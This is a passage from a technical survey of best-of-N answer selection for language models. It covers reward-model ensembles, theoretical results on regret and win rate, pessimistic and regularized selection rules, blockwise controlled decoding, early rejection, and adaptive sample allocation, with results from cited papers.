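Averaging makes most sense when the members are about equally good. Members that differ only by seed usually are, but a collection of publicly available reward models may not be. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, tested such a collection by drawing 100 answers to each question from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, the average accuracy was:

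| Selection method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single sample | 68.4% |
| Mean of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority voting | 72.2% |
| Highest-ranked single reward model | 72.7% |
| Weaver, a weighted ensemble | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection (pass@100) | 91.9% |

Averaging ten reward models was worse than using the highest-ranked one alone. Weaver, the group's own method, combines 33 reward models and language models prompted as judges. It turns their scores into votes on whether an answer is correct, discards the weakest models, and gives more weight to those it estimates to be more accurate. It estimates accuracy mostly without correctness labels, from how often the models agree. If two models' errors are independent, their rate of agreement depends only on their accuracies and on the share of answers that are correct, which Weaver estimates from labels on 1% of the data.

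Part of Weaver's lead in the table may come from its larger pool of voters. Weighting can still help, since in a separate test on the full pool, weights fitted with the correct answers beat plain averaging by up to 11.2 points. The method's weak point is its assumption that voters make independent errors. Voters that share an error agree with each other, which makes them appear more accurate than they are. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the diminishing returns from extra voters to correlated biases on hard questions. The experiments used questions with known answers, so they don't show how well Weaver would select answers that people prefer.

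Running all 33 voters takes a lot of compute, but a 400-million-parameter model trained to imitate their combined score kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy with at most 3% of the scoring compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead saves compute by attaching several small scoring layers to one shared network and taking the minimum of their scores. Because the ensemble members share a pretrained model, they probably share many errors too. Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, train a reward model with several internal experts and merge them into one network of ordinary size. The merged model mostly did better than four-member ensembles when they used it for PPO, but they don't report results for best-of-N. *FUSE* (2026) shows that scoring an answer several times with the same model averages out the randomness in the model's judgments but leaves its average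 accuracy unchanged, so repeated scoring is no substitute for an ensemble.

Uncertainty can also be estimated for a single reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal features, then lowers an answer's score when the prediction is poor, a sign that the answer is unusual. On GSM8K at N = 512, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. The penalty targets answers far from the training data, where all the members of an ensemble may make the same mistake. It also favors answers in the expected format, which probably helps on math problems whose answers a program has to read. It would do little about overrated answers that resemble ordinary ones, such as a summary that is slightly too long.

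## Whether best-of-N is optimal, and the selection rules proposed to improve it

Ensembles change the score that best-of-N maximizes, but researchers have also tried replacing the argmax, since always taking the top score favors answers that the reward model overrates. Two theoretical papers differ on whether this is necessary, though their theorems are compatible because they have different goals and assumptions. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N can fall short of the best achievable average reward, even with the best choice of N. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that with a well-chosen N it is close to optimal at winning comparisons.

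### When the goal is a high average reward

For a single prompt, Huang and colleagues compare best-of-N with a better policy π*, which can be any distribution over answers. They define regret as the amount by which π* beats best-of-N in average true reward. The smallest achievable regret depends on the reward model's error and on the starting model's coverage of π*'s answers.

They measure the error on the starting model's own answers:

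ε² = average of (r(x, y) − r*(x, y))² over y drawn from π₀

where r* is the true reward. Coverage describes how much probability the starting model already gives to the answers that π* favors:

κ = average of π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) over y drawn from π*

If 10% of the starting model's answers are correct and π* picks a correct answer at random, the ratio is 10 for every correct answer, so κ = 10. A larger κ means worse coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that a method limited to sampling and scoring answers cannot guarantee a regret below about ε√κ, however many samples it draws.

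For best-of-N, they prove that the regret is at most of the order of

R · κ · log(R/ε) / N + ε√N

where R is the highest possible reward. The first term falls as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an answer as good as those of π*. The second term grows with N. Best-of-N never makes an answer more than N times as probable as before, so the mean squared error on selected answers can be as high as Nε², which corresponds to a typical error of ε√N.

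For example, suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.01. The reward model might overrate one answer in 100 by 0.1, or one answer in 10,000 by a full point, since both give the same ε. Best-of-100 will often select an answer overrated by 0.1 but rarely one overrated by a full point, while best-of-10,000 will often select either. Raising N therefore makes rarer and worse errors more likely to be selected, and the operator can't tell from ε which kind the reward model makes.

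The best N balances the two terms and gives a regret that shrinks like ε^(2/3), while the lower bound for all methods shrinks like ε. At ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, the regret is 0.01 and the lower bound is 0.001. Huang and colleagues also show that no choice of N closes this gap in the worst case, because for every N there is a problem with good coverage on which best-of-N has a regret of about ε^(2/3). This worst-case result doesn't show that best-of-N loses this much on ordinary prompts.

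Under a stricter condition, called uniform coverage, the regret of tuned best-of-N shrinks with ε as fast as possible. Let κ_max be the largest value of π*/π₀ for any answer. With N around κ_max · log(R/ε), the regret is about ε√κ_max, apart from a logarithmic factor. When answers are either right or wrong, and π* picks a correct one at random, κ and κ_max are equal, so best-of-N is nearly optimal.

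With graded rewards, κ_max can be much larger than κ. Suppose π* gives probability 0.001 to an answer that the starting model writes once in a million samples, and otherwise follows the starting model. Then κ_max is 1,000, while κ is only about 2. Sriraman and Block think κ_max is unlikely to be moderate when graded answers are the length that current models write. The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so small differences between two models at each token can multiply into a very large ratio.

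### How InferenceTimePessimism selects an answer

In best-of-N, N controls both how many answers the system sees and how strongly it optimizes the score. Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, that uses a separate parameter β for the strength of optimization. It aims for the policy π that maximizes

average reward model score − β · (κ_π − 1)/2

where κ_π is the coverage coefficient of π itself. The penalty is the chi-squared divergence from the starting model. The average reward model error under π is at most ε√κ_π, so the penalty grows as the predicted reward becomes less trustworthy. This is the pessimism in the name. The solution is

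π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · max(0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β)

where the cutoff λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The algorithm approximates this distribution in three steps.

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the λ for which max(0, (r − λ)/β) averages 1 over the N answers.
3. Go through a batch of answers in order, accept each one scoring above λ with probability (r − λ)/(R − λ), and return the first accepted answer.

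The published algorithm draws a new batch for step 3, but the group reused the first batch in its experiments. The group used best-of-N whenever the algorithm accepted nothing.

The four bicycle summaries from earlier have scores of 2.3 for D, 1.9 for A, 0.4 for B and −1.6 for C. With β = 0.5, the cutoff is 1.1. If the highest possible score is 3.5, the algorithm accepts D half the time and A a third of the time, and always rejects B and C. Over many samples, it returns D 60% of the time and A 40%. With β = 2, the cutoff falls to −1.13 and the algorithm returns D 43% of the time, A 38% and B 19%, while with β = 0.1 it returns only D.

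Under InferenceTimePessimism, an answer's probability rises in proportion to its score above the cutoff, whereas under the exponentially tilted policy it rises exponentially. This also makes InferenceTimePessimism's distribution much easier to sample. Rejection sampling needs on the order of R/β draws for it, compared with e^(R/β) for the tilted policy. If R/β is 15, that is about 15 draws compared with 3.3 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

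With β = ε/√κ and enough samples, InferenceTimePessimism has regret of order ε√κ, which is the best possible. For a fixed β, the guarantee holds however large N becomes. Accuracy can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but not below that level.

This guarantee requires on the order of 1/ε samples, while best-of-N reaches its own weaker guarantee with about ε^(−2/3). At ε = 0.001, that is roughly 1,000 samples compared with 100. Operators rarely know κ or ε, so they have to find β by experiment. Unlike best-of-N, the algorithm uses the size of each score, so a change in the reward model's scale requires a new β.

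### When the goal is to win comparisons

Sriraman and Block instead measure win rate, the chance that a policy's answer has a higher true reward than a single sample from the starting model, with ties counted as half. People usually evaluate open-ended answers by comparing them, and reward models are trained on comparisons, so nobody observes a numerical true reward. Squared error is also poorly suited to best-of-N because multiplying every score by ten changes the error but not the answer selected.

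They therefore replace ε with the pairwise error ε_pw, the share of random pairs of the starting model's answers that the reward model puts in the wrong order. (If only one of the two rewards has a tie, the pair counts as half an error.) For coverage, they use the part of π*'s probability that exceeds M times the starting model's:

E_M = sum over all answers of max(0, π*(y|x) − M · π₀(y|x))

In the example with the one-in-a-million answer, E_M at M = 100 is 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009. The poorly covered answer barely counts because π* rarely gives it. The regret in win rate is then at most of the order of

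N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = N / log(1/ε_pw)

As before, the first term is the loss from the reward model's mistakes, and the second is the loss from missing good answers that N samples are unlikely to include.

Sriraman and Block prove that no method with the same access to the two models can guarantee a regret below the order of M · ε_pw + E_M, minimized over M. Tuned best-of-N matches this limit up to a logarithmic factor, so it is statistically optimal. The proof assumes that no single answer has positive probability, a reasonable approximation for long answers. Best-of-N is also computationally optimal in the worst case. For every M, there are problems with E_M = 0 where any method needs about M samples to get close to π*, even with a perfect reward model, and best-of-N needs only about that many.

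The theorem requires only weak conditions, but its guarantee is also weak. A single sample wins half its comparisons against another, so its regret is never more than 0.5. If the reward model misorders 10% of pairs, the first term of the bound alone passes 0.5 at N = 5, even without the logarithm. In practice, best-of-N has helped at much larger N, such as 64 in WebGPT. The theorem shows how the trade-off scales, but operators can't use it to choose N.

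The result also weakens when the opponent is a different model, as in benchmarks that compare every system with GPT-4. The harm from reward model errors is then multiplied by L, the largest ratio, across all answers, of the opponent's probability of giving an answer to the starting model's. L could be very large if the opponent is much stronger.

Best-of-N can still overoptimize under this measure, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant that draws N answers, keeps the ⌈N/M⌉ with the highest scores, and returns one of them at random. With N = 1,000 and M = 50, it picks from the top 20. If N is no larger than M, the variant is the same as ordinary best-of-N.

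As N grows, the variant approaches a random draw from the top 1/M of the starting model's answers. In that limit, no answer is more than M times as probable as it was under the starting model. The regret is at most of the order of E_M + M · ε_pw + 1/N, so extra samples no longer increase the regret caused by reward model errors. They also soon stop helping much, since going from 100 samples to infinitely many lowers this bound by only 0.01, ignoring constants.

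An operator still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-N to remain dominant where performance doesn't have to hold up as N grows. They also construct problems on which the chi-squared rule behind InferenceTimePessimism has many times the win-rate regret of their variant, even with the best β. Their paper is purely theoretical.

### Two policies that the measures rank differently

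Imagine a comparison system whose answers are all worth 50 points, and two policies competing against it. All the values are invented.

| | Value of its answers | Average reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 60 on 99% of prompts, −1,000 on 1% | 49.4 | 99% |
| Policy 2 | 60 on 80% of prompts, 50 on 20% | 58.0 | 90% |

Policy 1 has a higher win rate but a lower average reward than the system it beats. This can happen because a loss lowers the win rate by the same amount whether the answer is slightly worse or disastrous.

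Best-of-N could easily produce something like Policy 1. If the starting model writes a disastrous answer once in 10,000 samples, and the reward model scores it above everything else, best-of-100 will return it on about 1% of prompts. The pairwise error barely increases, because the faulty score affects only about 0.02% of random pairs. The squared error increases more, since overrating one answer in 10,000 by 1,060 points gives an ε of 10.6 points. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error does not limit the loss in average reward if rewards can be arbitrarily large.

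Average reward is the better measure where one bad answer can outweigh many small improvements, as in medical advice or commands that an agent runs on a live system. To use it, someone has to decide, at least roughly, how bad the worst outcomes are. Win rate suits summaries, casual conversation and creative writing better, because people can say which answer they prefer but have no natural scale for scoring them, and a poor answer does little harm. For questions with right and wrong answers, the choice doesn't matter, because the win rate is 50% plus half the difference in accuracy.

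### Penalties, random choice and tempering

Several other methods keep the N samples but change how the scores determine the choice. Jinnai and colleagues proposed regularized best-of-N in 2024, which adjusts each score before taking the argmax. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) tested its two original versions and added the third one below. Each version has one extra parameter, β.

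- **Probability:** maximize r(x, y) + β log π₀(y|x), which favors answers that the starting model finds likely. This is a KL penalty on a policy that always returns y.
- **Distance:** maximize r(x, y) − β · (average distance from y to the N samples), which favors typical answers. The distance between two answers is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which are vectors that represent their meaning.
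- **Length:** maximize r(x, y) − β/|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens.

The probability version favors short answers, since every additional token lowers an answer's probability. Suppose the log probabilities of the bicycle summaries are −40 for A, −15 for B, −25 for C and −60 for D. With β = 0.05, the rule correctly picks A instead of the overrated D. With β = 0.1, it picks B, which is short and vague. The length version penalizes short answers most, so it would add to the bias of a reward model that already overvalues length.

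Ichihara and colleagues explain why such penalties might protect against reward model errors. If a policy can choose at random, maximizing the average score minus a KL penalty is the same as maximizing the lowest average score an adversary could produce by changing the rewards within a limited set. The penalized policy therefore has the best worst case, provided the reward model's true errors lie in that set. They didn't test whether the errors do. The result also doesn't directly cover the original rules, which always return a single best answer.

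Soft best-of-N returns each candidate with probability proportional to e^(r/β). The selection is close to the argmax when β is small and close to uniformly random when β is large. This randomness helps when scores are close. But if one candidate is greatly overrated, soft best-of-N returns it almost every time, as the exponentially tilted policy does.

The same researchers also proposed best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution with a chosen mean instead of fixing N. It closely approximates the tilted policy when scores are uniformly distributed. HedgeTune, their method for hedging against reward error, can choose N for best-of-N and can also tune soft best-of-N and best-of-Poisson. Sriraman and Block say that neither regularized nor soft selection has a substantially better theoretical guarantee than best-of-N.

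Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine soft selection with the probability adjustment. Their target distribution is proportional to

π₀(y|x)^α · e^(w · r(x, y))

The system draws N answers from the starting model π₀ and returns one, choosing each with probability proportional to π₀(y|x)^(α−1) · e^(w · r(x, y)). Here α tempers the starting model, and w sets how strongly the reward r tilts the result. The exponent is α − 1 because the samples already follow π₀. Setting α = 1 gives soft best-of-N, while higher values favor answers that are likely under π₀ and lower values favor unlikely ones. Always taking the highest-weighted answer gives the probability version of regularized best-of-N.

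Wang and colleagues fit α and w by gradient ascent on a small set of prompts whose answers they can check. The weight w can become negative, which helps if the reward model is wrong more often than right. The same formula can combine several language models and reward models, each with its own weight. In their simplified model of yes-or-no questions, combining four experts that are each 84% accurate gives 97.7% accuracy if their errors are independent, but only 89.7% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

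### Whether the gains survive a tuned N

All these rules have a parameter to tune, so a fair comparison also tunes N for plain best-of-N. Huang and colleagues didn't do this in their main experiments. They generated about 20,000 answers per prompt, drew repeated subsets, and compared InferenceTimePessimism at its best β with best-of-N with N fixed at 8,192. The table shows the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to a single sample for OASST and ArmoRM, the smallest and largest of the four reward models.

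| Starting model | OASST: pessimism | OASST: best-of-8,192 | ArmoRM: pessimism | ArmoRM: best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.9 | −5.6 | 12.4 | 13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | 0.3 | −3.1 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.2 | −12.1 | 53.2 | 63.7 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 5.2 | −4.4 | 29.7 | 30.5 |

With OASST, InferenceTimePessimism did better than best-of-N for every starting model. But setting N = 1 would have brought best-of-N's loss to zero, leaving a difference of at most 5.2. The difference at the best N is probably smaller still, since best-of-N's accuracy with OASST rose before it fell. With ArmoRM, best-of-N did better for every starting model, even at 8,192 samples. With the two middle-sized reward models, the differences were smaller, at most 3.0 in either direction.

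Huang and colleagues offer a likely explanation for ArmoRM. On one representative GSM8K prompt, ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong answer was lower than its highest score for a correct one, so best-of-N would always select a correct answer if N were large enough. A cautious rule loses accuracy in such a case.

Huang and colleagues ran the same comparison on college mathematics and chemistry questions and on harder problems from the MATH dataset. Many of the differences were too small to be statistically significant. The largest was with OASST and Mistral on MATH, where InferenceTimePessimism raised accuracy by 10.3% and best-of-8,192 lowered it by 20.1%. In an appendix, they report that InferenceTimePessimism and best-of-N with a properly tuned N performed similarly. They attribute this to the tasks, which all have right and wrong answers, a setting where their theory predicts that best-of-N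 will do well. They also ran a small test on open-ended prompts, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, but the results were too noisy to tell the methods apart. InferenceTimePessimism therefore remains largely untested in the case where their theory favors it, when answers are graded rather than simply right or wrong and uniform coverage is poor.

When N was much too large, InferenceTimePessimism overoptimized less than best-of-N over a fairly wide range of β, though avoiding overoptimization entirely usually took some tuning. It didn't save much computation, because it used all N samples to calculate λ even when it accepted an early answer.

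Ichihara and colleagues tested regularized selection on open-ended prompts, using 128 answers per prompt from a Mistral model. They chose β on separate prompts, but compared each rule with plain best-of-N over all 128 samples. They used another reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, as the judge. The table shows the range of win rates against best-of-128 across five reward models, where 50% means no difference.

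| Rule | AlpacaFarm | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 49.0–50.7% | 49.9–62.2% | 49.9–52.5% |
| Length | 50.1–52.0% | 50.0–54.8% | 49.9–52.7% |
| Probability | 26.2–50.0% | 40.4–50.0% | 13.9–50.0% |
| Single random sample | 3.0–30.3% | 7.1–52.7% | 0.8–23.7% |

Most of the gains are small, and the probability version never beat best-of-N. The one large gain, 62.2%, came from a reward model whose rankings had only a 0.09 correlation with the judge's. With that reward model, a single random sample also beat best-of-128, winning 52.7% of the time, so lowering N would have recovered some of the gain, though perhaps not all of it. Choosing the most typical answer without any reward model won 57.4% of the time, which suggests that much of the benefit came from choosing typical answers. With the most accurate of the five reward models, the distance rule made no measurable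 difference.

The length rule was more consistent, but its gains may partly come from the judge's bias toward longer answers. Ichihara and colleagues also tested randomized versions of the first two rules. The randomized distance rule won between 49.5% and 51.2% of comparisons, while the randomized probability rule won only 1.4% to 42.3%. The probability rule's low win rates are hard to reconcile with its formula, which becomes almost the same as ordinary best-of-N when β is small. They are probably due to the implementation or the choice of β, so they are weak evidence against KL-regularized selection.

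Wang and colleagues report that calibrating their weights makes selection more robust to reward hacking while preserving performance on visual questions and GSM8K. The visual questions are an easy setting for the method because each has at most five one-letter answers. The calibration also needs checked answers, which an operator could use to tune N instead.

The invented reward model from earlier gives a rough idea of how much Sriraman and Block's variant could help. That model is perfect except that it ranks one answer in a thousand, of only average quality, above all the others. Plain best-of-N does best at about N = 130, where it raises average quality by 2.28 standard deviations. The variant, choosing at random from the top 1% of 1,000 samples, raises it by 2.40, a 5% larger gain for nearly eight times as many samples. With N raised to 10,000, the variant would still gain about 2.4,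 while plain best-of-N would return an overrated answer almost every time.

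## Selecting partial answers and varying N to reduce cost

The selection rules in the last section change which answer is chosen, but the system still has to generate all N. If answers average 300 tokens, best-of-64 requires generating 19,200 tokens to show the user 300. Every prompt gets the same N, even an easy one whose first few answers are as good as any the model will write. The user also sees nothing until the system has finished and scored every candidate. Researchers have tried to reduce this computation and delay by judging answers before they are complete and by varying N between prompts.

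### Scoring an unfinished answer

Reward models learn from complete answers, so their scores for fragments can be unreliable. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, instead train a prefix scorer, a model that reads a prompt and the beginning of an answer and predicts the final reward. Its target is the value function:

V(x, prefix) = average of r(x, y) over the answers y that the starting model would write from that prefix

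They trained the prefix scorer in two ways. The first, CD-FUDGE, is based on a 2021 method called FUDGE. It samples complete answers from the starting model, scores them, and trains the prefix scorer to predict that score from every prefix. The loss is the squared error, which is smallest when the scorer predicts the average score, so with enough samples it learns V. But a prefix in the training data usually has only one ending, so a promising prefix gets a low target if that ending happens to be bad.

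CD-Q, the group's own method, uses the fact that the value of a prefix is the average value of its possible next steps. For an unfinished prefix, the target is

sum over next tokens z of π₀(z | x, prefix) · V(x, prefix + z)

where V is the scorer's own current prediction. For a finished answer, the target is the actual reward. Averaging over every possible next token removes much of the luck of a single ending. The training answers don't have to come from the starting model, though CD-Q does need that model's next-token probabilities.

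The scorer can then steer every token. In tokenwise control, the system draws the next token z with probability proportional to

π₀(z | x, prefix) · e^(λ · V(x, prefix + z))

where λ sets the strength. If two tokens are equally likely under the starting model and one has a value one point higher, λ = 2 raises its probability from 50% to 88%. This is exponential tilting again, applied to tokens instead of whole answers. It doesn't reproduce the tilted policy over whole answers, because V assumes that the starting model will write the rest without further steering.

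### Choosing one block at a time

Blockwise best-of-K applies best-of-N to an answer one block at a time. The system draws K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest prefix score, and repeats from there until the answer ends. As an example with invented scores, suppose K = 3 and the bicycle summary takes two blocks.

| Block | Candidate | Predicted final score |
|---|---|---|
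| 1 | **Lent my roommate my bike, he bent the wheel** | 1.3 |
| 1 | Trouble with my roommate over a bike | 0.4 |
| 1 | My roommate lent me his bike | −1.5 |
| 2 | **and won't pay. Can I take the repair out of our next shared bill?** | 1.9 |
| 2 | and won't pay for it. | 1.2 |
| 2 | and I'm annoyed. | 0.8 |

The system keeps the accurate opening, writes three endings for it, and keeps the ending with the right question. It writes six blocks in total, as many tokens as three complete summaries. Ordinary best-of-3 would write only one ending for each opening, so the good ending would have to follow the good opening by luck.

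The disadvantage is that the system can't undo a selection. If the scorer had given "Trouble with my roommate over a bike" a value of 1.5, every later candidate would have started with that vague opening. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it scores only complete answers.

Each block also moves the output further from the starting model. Mudgal and colleagues multiply the usual bound on the KL divergence by the average number of blocks, so the bound is 0.86 nats for the two-block example and 0.43 nats for best-of-3.

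### Blockwise selection against best-of-K, PPO and direct preference methods

Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, as the starting model and as the basis of the prefix scorer. They compared their method with best-of-K over whole answers, PPO, direct preference optimization (DPO) and identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO with different regularization. For DPO and IPO, they sampled new pairs of answers during training and labeled them with the reward. They plotted reward or win rate against KL divergence, up to about 10 nats.

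The first task was to write longer replies in Reddit conversations, with a reward that depended only on length. Blockwise CD-Q and best-of-K increased length the most for a given KL, ahead of PPO, DPO and IPO. With K = 6, blockwise CD-Q reached about the same length and KL as best-of-50 while generating roughly an eighth as many tokens.

Length is an unusually easy reward because it involves no human judgment and the scorer only has to predict how long a reply will run. Best-of-K did best on the two tasks with human preferences. For helpful and harmless dialogue, which a larger PaLM 2 model judged, blockwise selection beat PPO and IPO by a wide margin, while tokenwise control was hardly better than the trained models. For Reddit summaries, blockwise CD-Q beat IPO.

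Errors in the prefix scorer probably explain part of this shortfall. The reward model matched people's preferences in 70.9% of held-out dialogue comparisons, compared with 63.1% for CD-Q and 62.9% for CD-FUDGE. These figures are for complete replies, and the scorers may well be less accurate on fragments. Blockwise selection takes the highest of K predictions at every block, so it repeatedly favors prefixes that the scorer overrates. On the length task, CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier than CD-Q's, and Mudgal and colleagues suspect that this is why it did badly when choosing blocks. Shorter blocks require more of these choices, and in tests with blocks of up to 32 tokens, they generally gave a lower dialogue win rate at the same KL.

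A separate scorer has practical advantages over training the language model. The same CD-Q scorer worked with two other PaLM 2 models without retraining and did about as well as best-of-K on them. Developers can also combine rewards while the system is running. For example, selecting for helpfulness and harmlessness made replies longer, and subtracting a length reward brought them back to their original length but lowered the win rate.

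Blockwise selection can also start from a DPO-trained model. On the dialogue task, this combination with K = 8 performed about as well as blockwise selection alone with K = 32, at a KL of about 5 nats. But best-of-4 on the same DPO model did just as well as blockwise selection with K = 4. The evidence for a large saving in samples is therefore strong for length but not for human preferences.

### Stronger selection from fewer tokens

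Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, found a large advantage for blocks on a different measure. Their method, RMOD, predicts several rewards for each block and gives more weight to the objectives that are doing worst. They tested it on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with two rewards (helpfulness and harmlessness) and answers of up to 256 tokens. The table shows the lower of the two rewards for RMOD and for a version that weights both objectives equally.

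| Selection | RMOD | Equal weights | Bound on KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-token blocks, K = 4 | 0.95 | 0.82 | about 9.4 |
| Full answers, K = 16 | 0.80 | 0.71 | about 3.0 |

Selecting blocks reached a higher reward with about a quarter of the tokens. Mudgal and colleagues found that shorter blocks are worse, but they compared methods at equal KL, while Son and colleagues let KL rise. Best-of-N would need about 34,000 samples to reach a divergence of 9.4 nats. With K = 4 and 15 blocks, an answer can become up to 4^15, or about a billion, times as probable as under the starting model, while best-of-16 can make it at most 16 times as probable. Optimization can therefore be strong even with a small K when the system selects many times per answer.

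The higher reward carried over only partly to an outside judge. Son and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then counted how often the lower of an answer's two ratings beat the lower rating of a single sample. With K = 16, RMOD won 59.1% of the time when selecting 16-token blocks. Full-answer best-of-16 won 52.6% when it selected by the lower of the two rewards. When the two rewards were weighted equally, however, blockwise selection won 57.6% and full-answer selection won 57.0%. Best-of-16 on the helpfulness reward alone won 58.5%. With 1,024 prompts, differences of a percentage point or less are within sampling error.

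Blockwise selection also takes longer, because the system has to stop and score candidates throughout the answer. On one GPU with K = 16, ordinary blockwise selection took 3.14 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 1.0 for best-of-16 and 0.32 for a single sample. At those rates, a user would see the first 16 tokens of a 256-token answer after about half a second, while best-of-16 would show nothing for 2.6 seconds. The complete answer would take about 8 seconds in blocks, which is still faster than most people read.

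### Dropping weak candidates early

A system can also use early scores just to decide which partial answers to abandon. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) do this with an ordinary reward model in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*. They start with far more answers than the GPU could finish, which is possible because answers use little memory while they are short.

1. Start a large batch of answers, chosen to fit the GPU's memory and the length of the prompt.
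2. Generate until memory is almost full.
3. Score every partial answer with the reward model and drop the lowest-scoring fraction α.
4. Continue the rest, repeating steps 2 and 3 until all remaining answers are complete.
5. Return the completed answer with the highest score.

Suppose the GPU has room for 120 complete answers of equal length, and α = 0.5. The method could start 1,920 answers, fill the GPU's memory when each is one sixteenth complete, and halve the batch four times to finish with 120 answers. It would generate as many tokens as 360 complete answers contain, 81% fewer than best-of-1,920. The reward model would run 3,720 times instead of 1,920, though mostly on short fragments.

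The method relies on partial scores predicting final ones. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 answers to one prompt, scored after 256 tokens and again at the end. Stopping every answer that scored below the eventual winner at 256 tokens would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens without changing the result. In practice the winner isn't known that early, so this is what perfect rejection could have saved on that prompt. The method can still reject an answer that scores low early but would have scored high at the end, and Sun and colleagues expect the correlation between partial and final scores to vary between prompts.

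With Llama 3 8B and one of the reward models, Speculative Rejection on one GPU matched the reward that best-of-N reached in a similar time on 16 to 32 GPUs. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Savings were smaller for the instruction-tuned version of Llama, whose shorter answers left fewer chances to reject. The comparison may favor Speculative Rejection somewhat, since it ran on a purpose-built inference system, while best-of-N ran on a standard library function.

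GPT-4 Turbo compared the selected answers with those of best-of-120. In this test, both methods used the ArmoRM reward model.

| Win rate against best-of-120 | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-3,840 | 76.1% | 59.2% | 53.4% |
| Speculative Rejection, α = 0.5 | 69.4% | 73.6% | 55.5% |

Early rejection lowered Mistral's score by almost seven points but did much better than best-of-3,840 for Llama 3 8B. A perfect imitation of best-of-N wouldn't produce a gain that large. Scoring partial answers probably changes which answers are kept, by favoring those that start well, and this can help or hurt depending on the model.

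### Giving some prompts more samples

Speculative Rejection uses less compute per candidate, but it doesn't account for whether a prompt needs many candidates. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) divides a fixed number of samples among a batch of prompts. In its simplest example, answers are either good or bad, and a sample is good 95% of the time for one prompt but only 5% of the time for another. With 25 samples each, an average of 1.72 of the two prompts get at least one good answer. Drawing 10 samples for each and then giving the remaining 30 to whichever prompt has no good answer yet raises the average to 1.87.

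Real reward scores aren't just good or bad, so AdaBoN estimates how much each prompt would gain:

1. Draw the same number of answers to every prompt and score them. Raman and colleagues spent 75% of the budget on this step.
2. Estimate each prompt's distribution of scores by smoothing the scores observed so far.
3. Simulate further draws from that distribution to predict how much each extra sample would raise the best score.
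4. Assign the remaining samples one at a time, always to the prompt with the largest predicted gain, then generate them all together.

Assigning samples one at a time is optimal if the estimated distributions are right, because each extra sample for a prompt adds less than the one before. The calculations took about a tenth of a second for a batch whose answers took minutes to generate. According to Raman and colleagues, an earlier method by Damani and colleagues instead trains a model to predict the gains, and this model must be retrained for each new language model, domain or budget.

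The experiments used batches of five prompts, with an average of 120 samples per prompt, on 12 combinations of language and reward models. AdaBoN's total reward was higher than that of an equal split in a median of 54% to 62% of trials, depending on the combination, where 50% means no difference. It also performed about as well as equal splits with budgets 20% larger, saving about a sixth of the samples at the same reward. Larger batches gave bigger gains. The same reward model was used to select the answers and to compare the allocations, so these results don't show whether people would notice an improvement.

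AdaBoN needs several prompts at once because it divides a budget of samples among them. As Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) point out in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, it always uses the full budget when there is only one prompt. In that case, it does the same work as best-of-N but in two rounds, which doubles the delay.

### Stopping when another sample isn't worth its cost

For a single prompt, the system can save samples by stopping early. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat this as Pandora's box, a problem from economics in which each box costs c to open and contains a random prize. If the distribution of prizes v is known and every box has the same one, the best strategy is to keep opening boxes until a prize reaches the threshold τ at which

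average of max(0, v − τ) = c

At the threshold τ, the expected improvement from opening one more box equals its cost. Suppose the prize is an answer's rank, from 0 to 1. The average improvement over τ is (1 − τ)²/2, so a cost of 0.0002 per sample gives τ = 0.98. The system stops at the first answer in the top 2%, which takes 50 samples on average, and the average rank of that answer is 0.99. Best-of-N needs 99 samples for the same average rank, so knowing the ranks exactly would save about half of the samples.

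Stopping this way also limits overoptimization. The returned answer is a random draw from the top 2%. Sriraman and Block's variant of best-of-N, with M = 50, approaches this same distribution. If one answer in a thousand is overrated and scores above all the rest, the stopping rule returns such an answer 5% of the time, compared with about 9% for best-of-99.

In practice, the system has to estimate the distribution of scores as it samples. Kalayci and colleagues start with a deliberately high estimate of the threshold, so that the system doesn't stop too soon, and lower it as the system scores more answers. They also put different prompts on a common scale by comparing each score with an estimate of the 99th-percentile score for that prompt. On two sets of prompts, their method matched the reward of best-of-N with 15 to 35% fewer samples. *BEACON* (2025) uses a Bayesian method that stops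 sooner when the scores are consistent than when they vary, and it needs no additional trained model.

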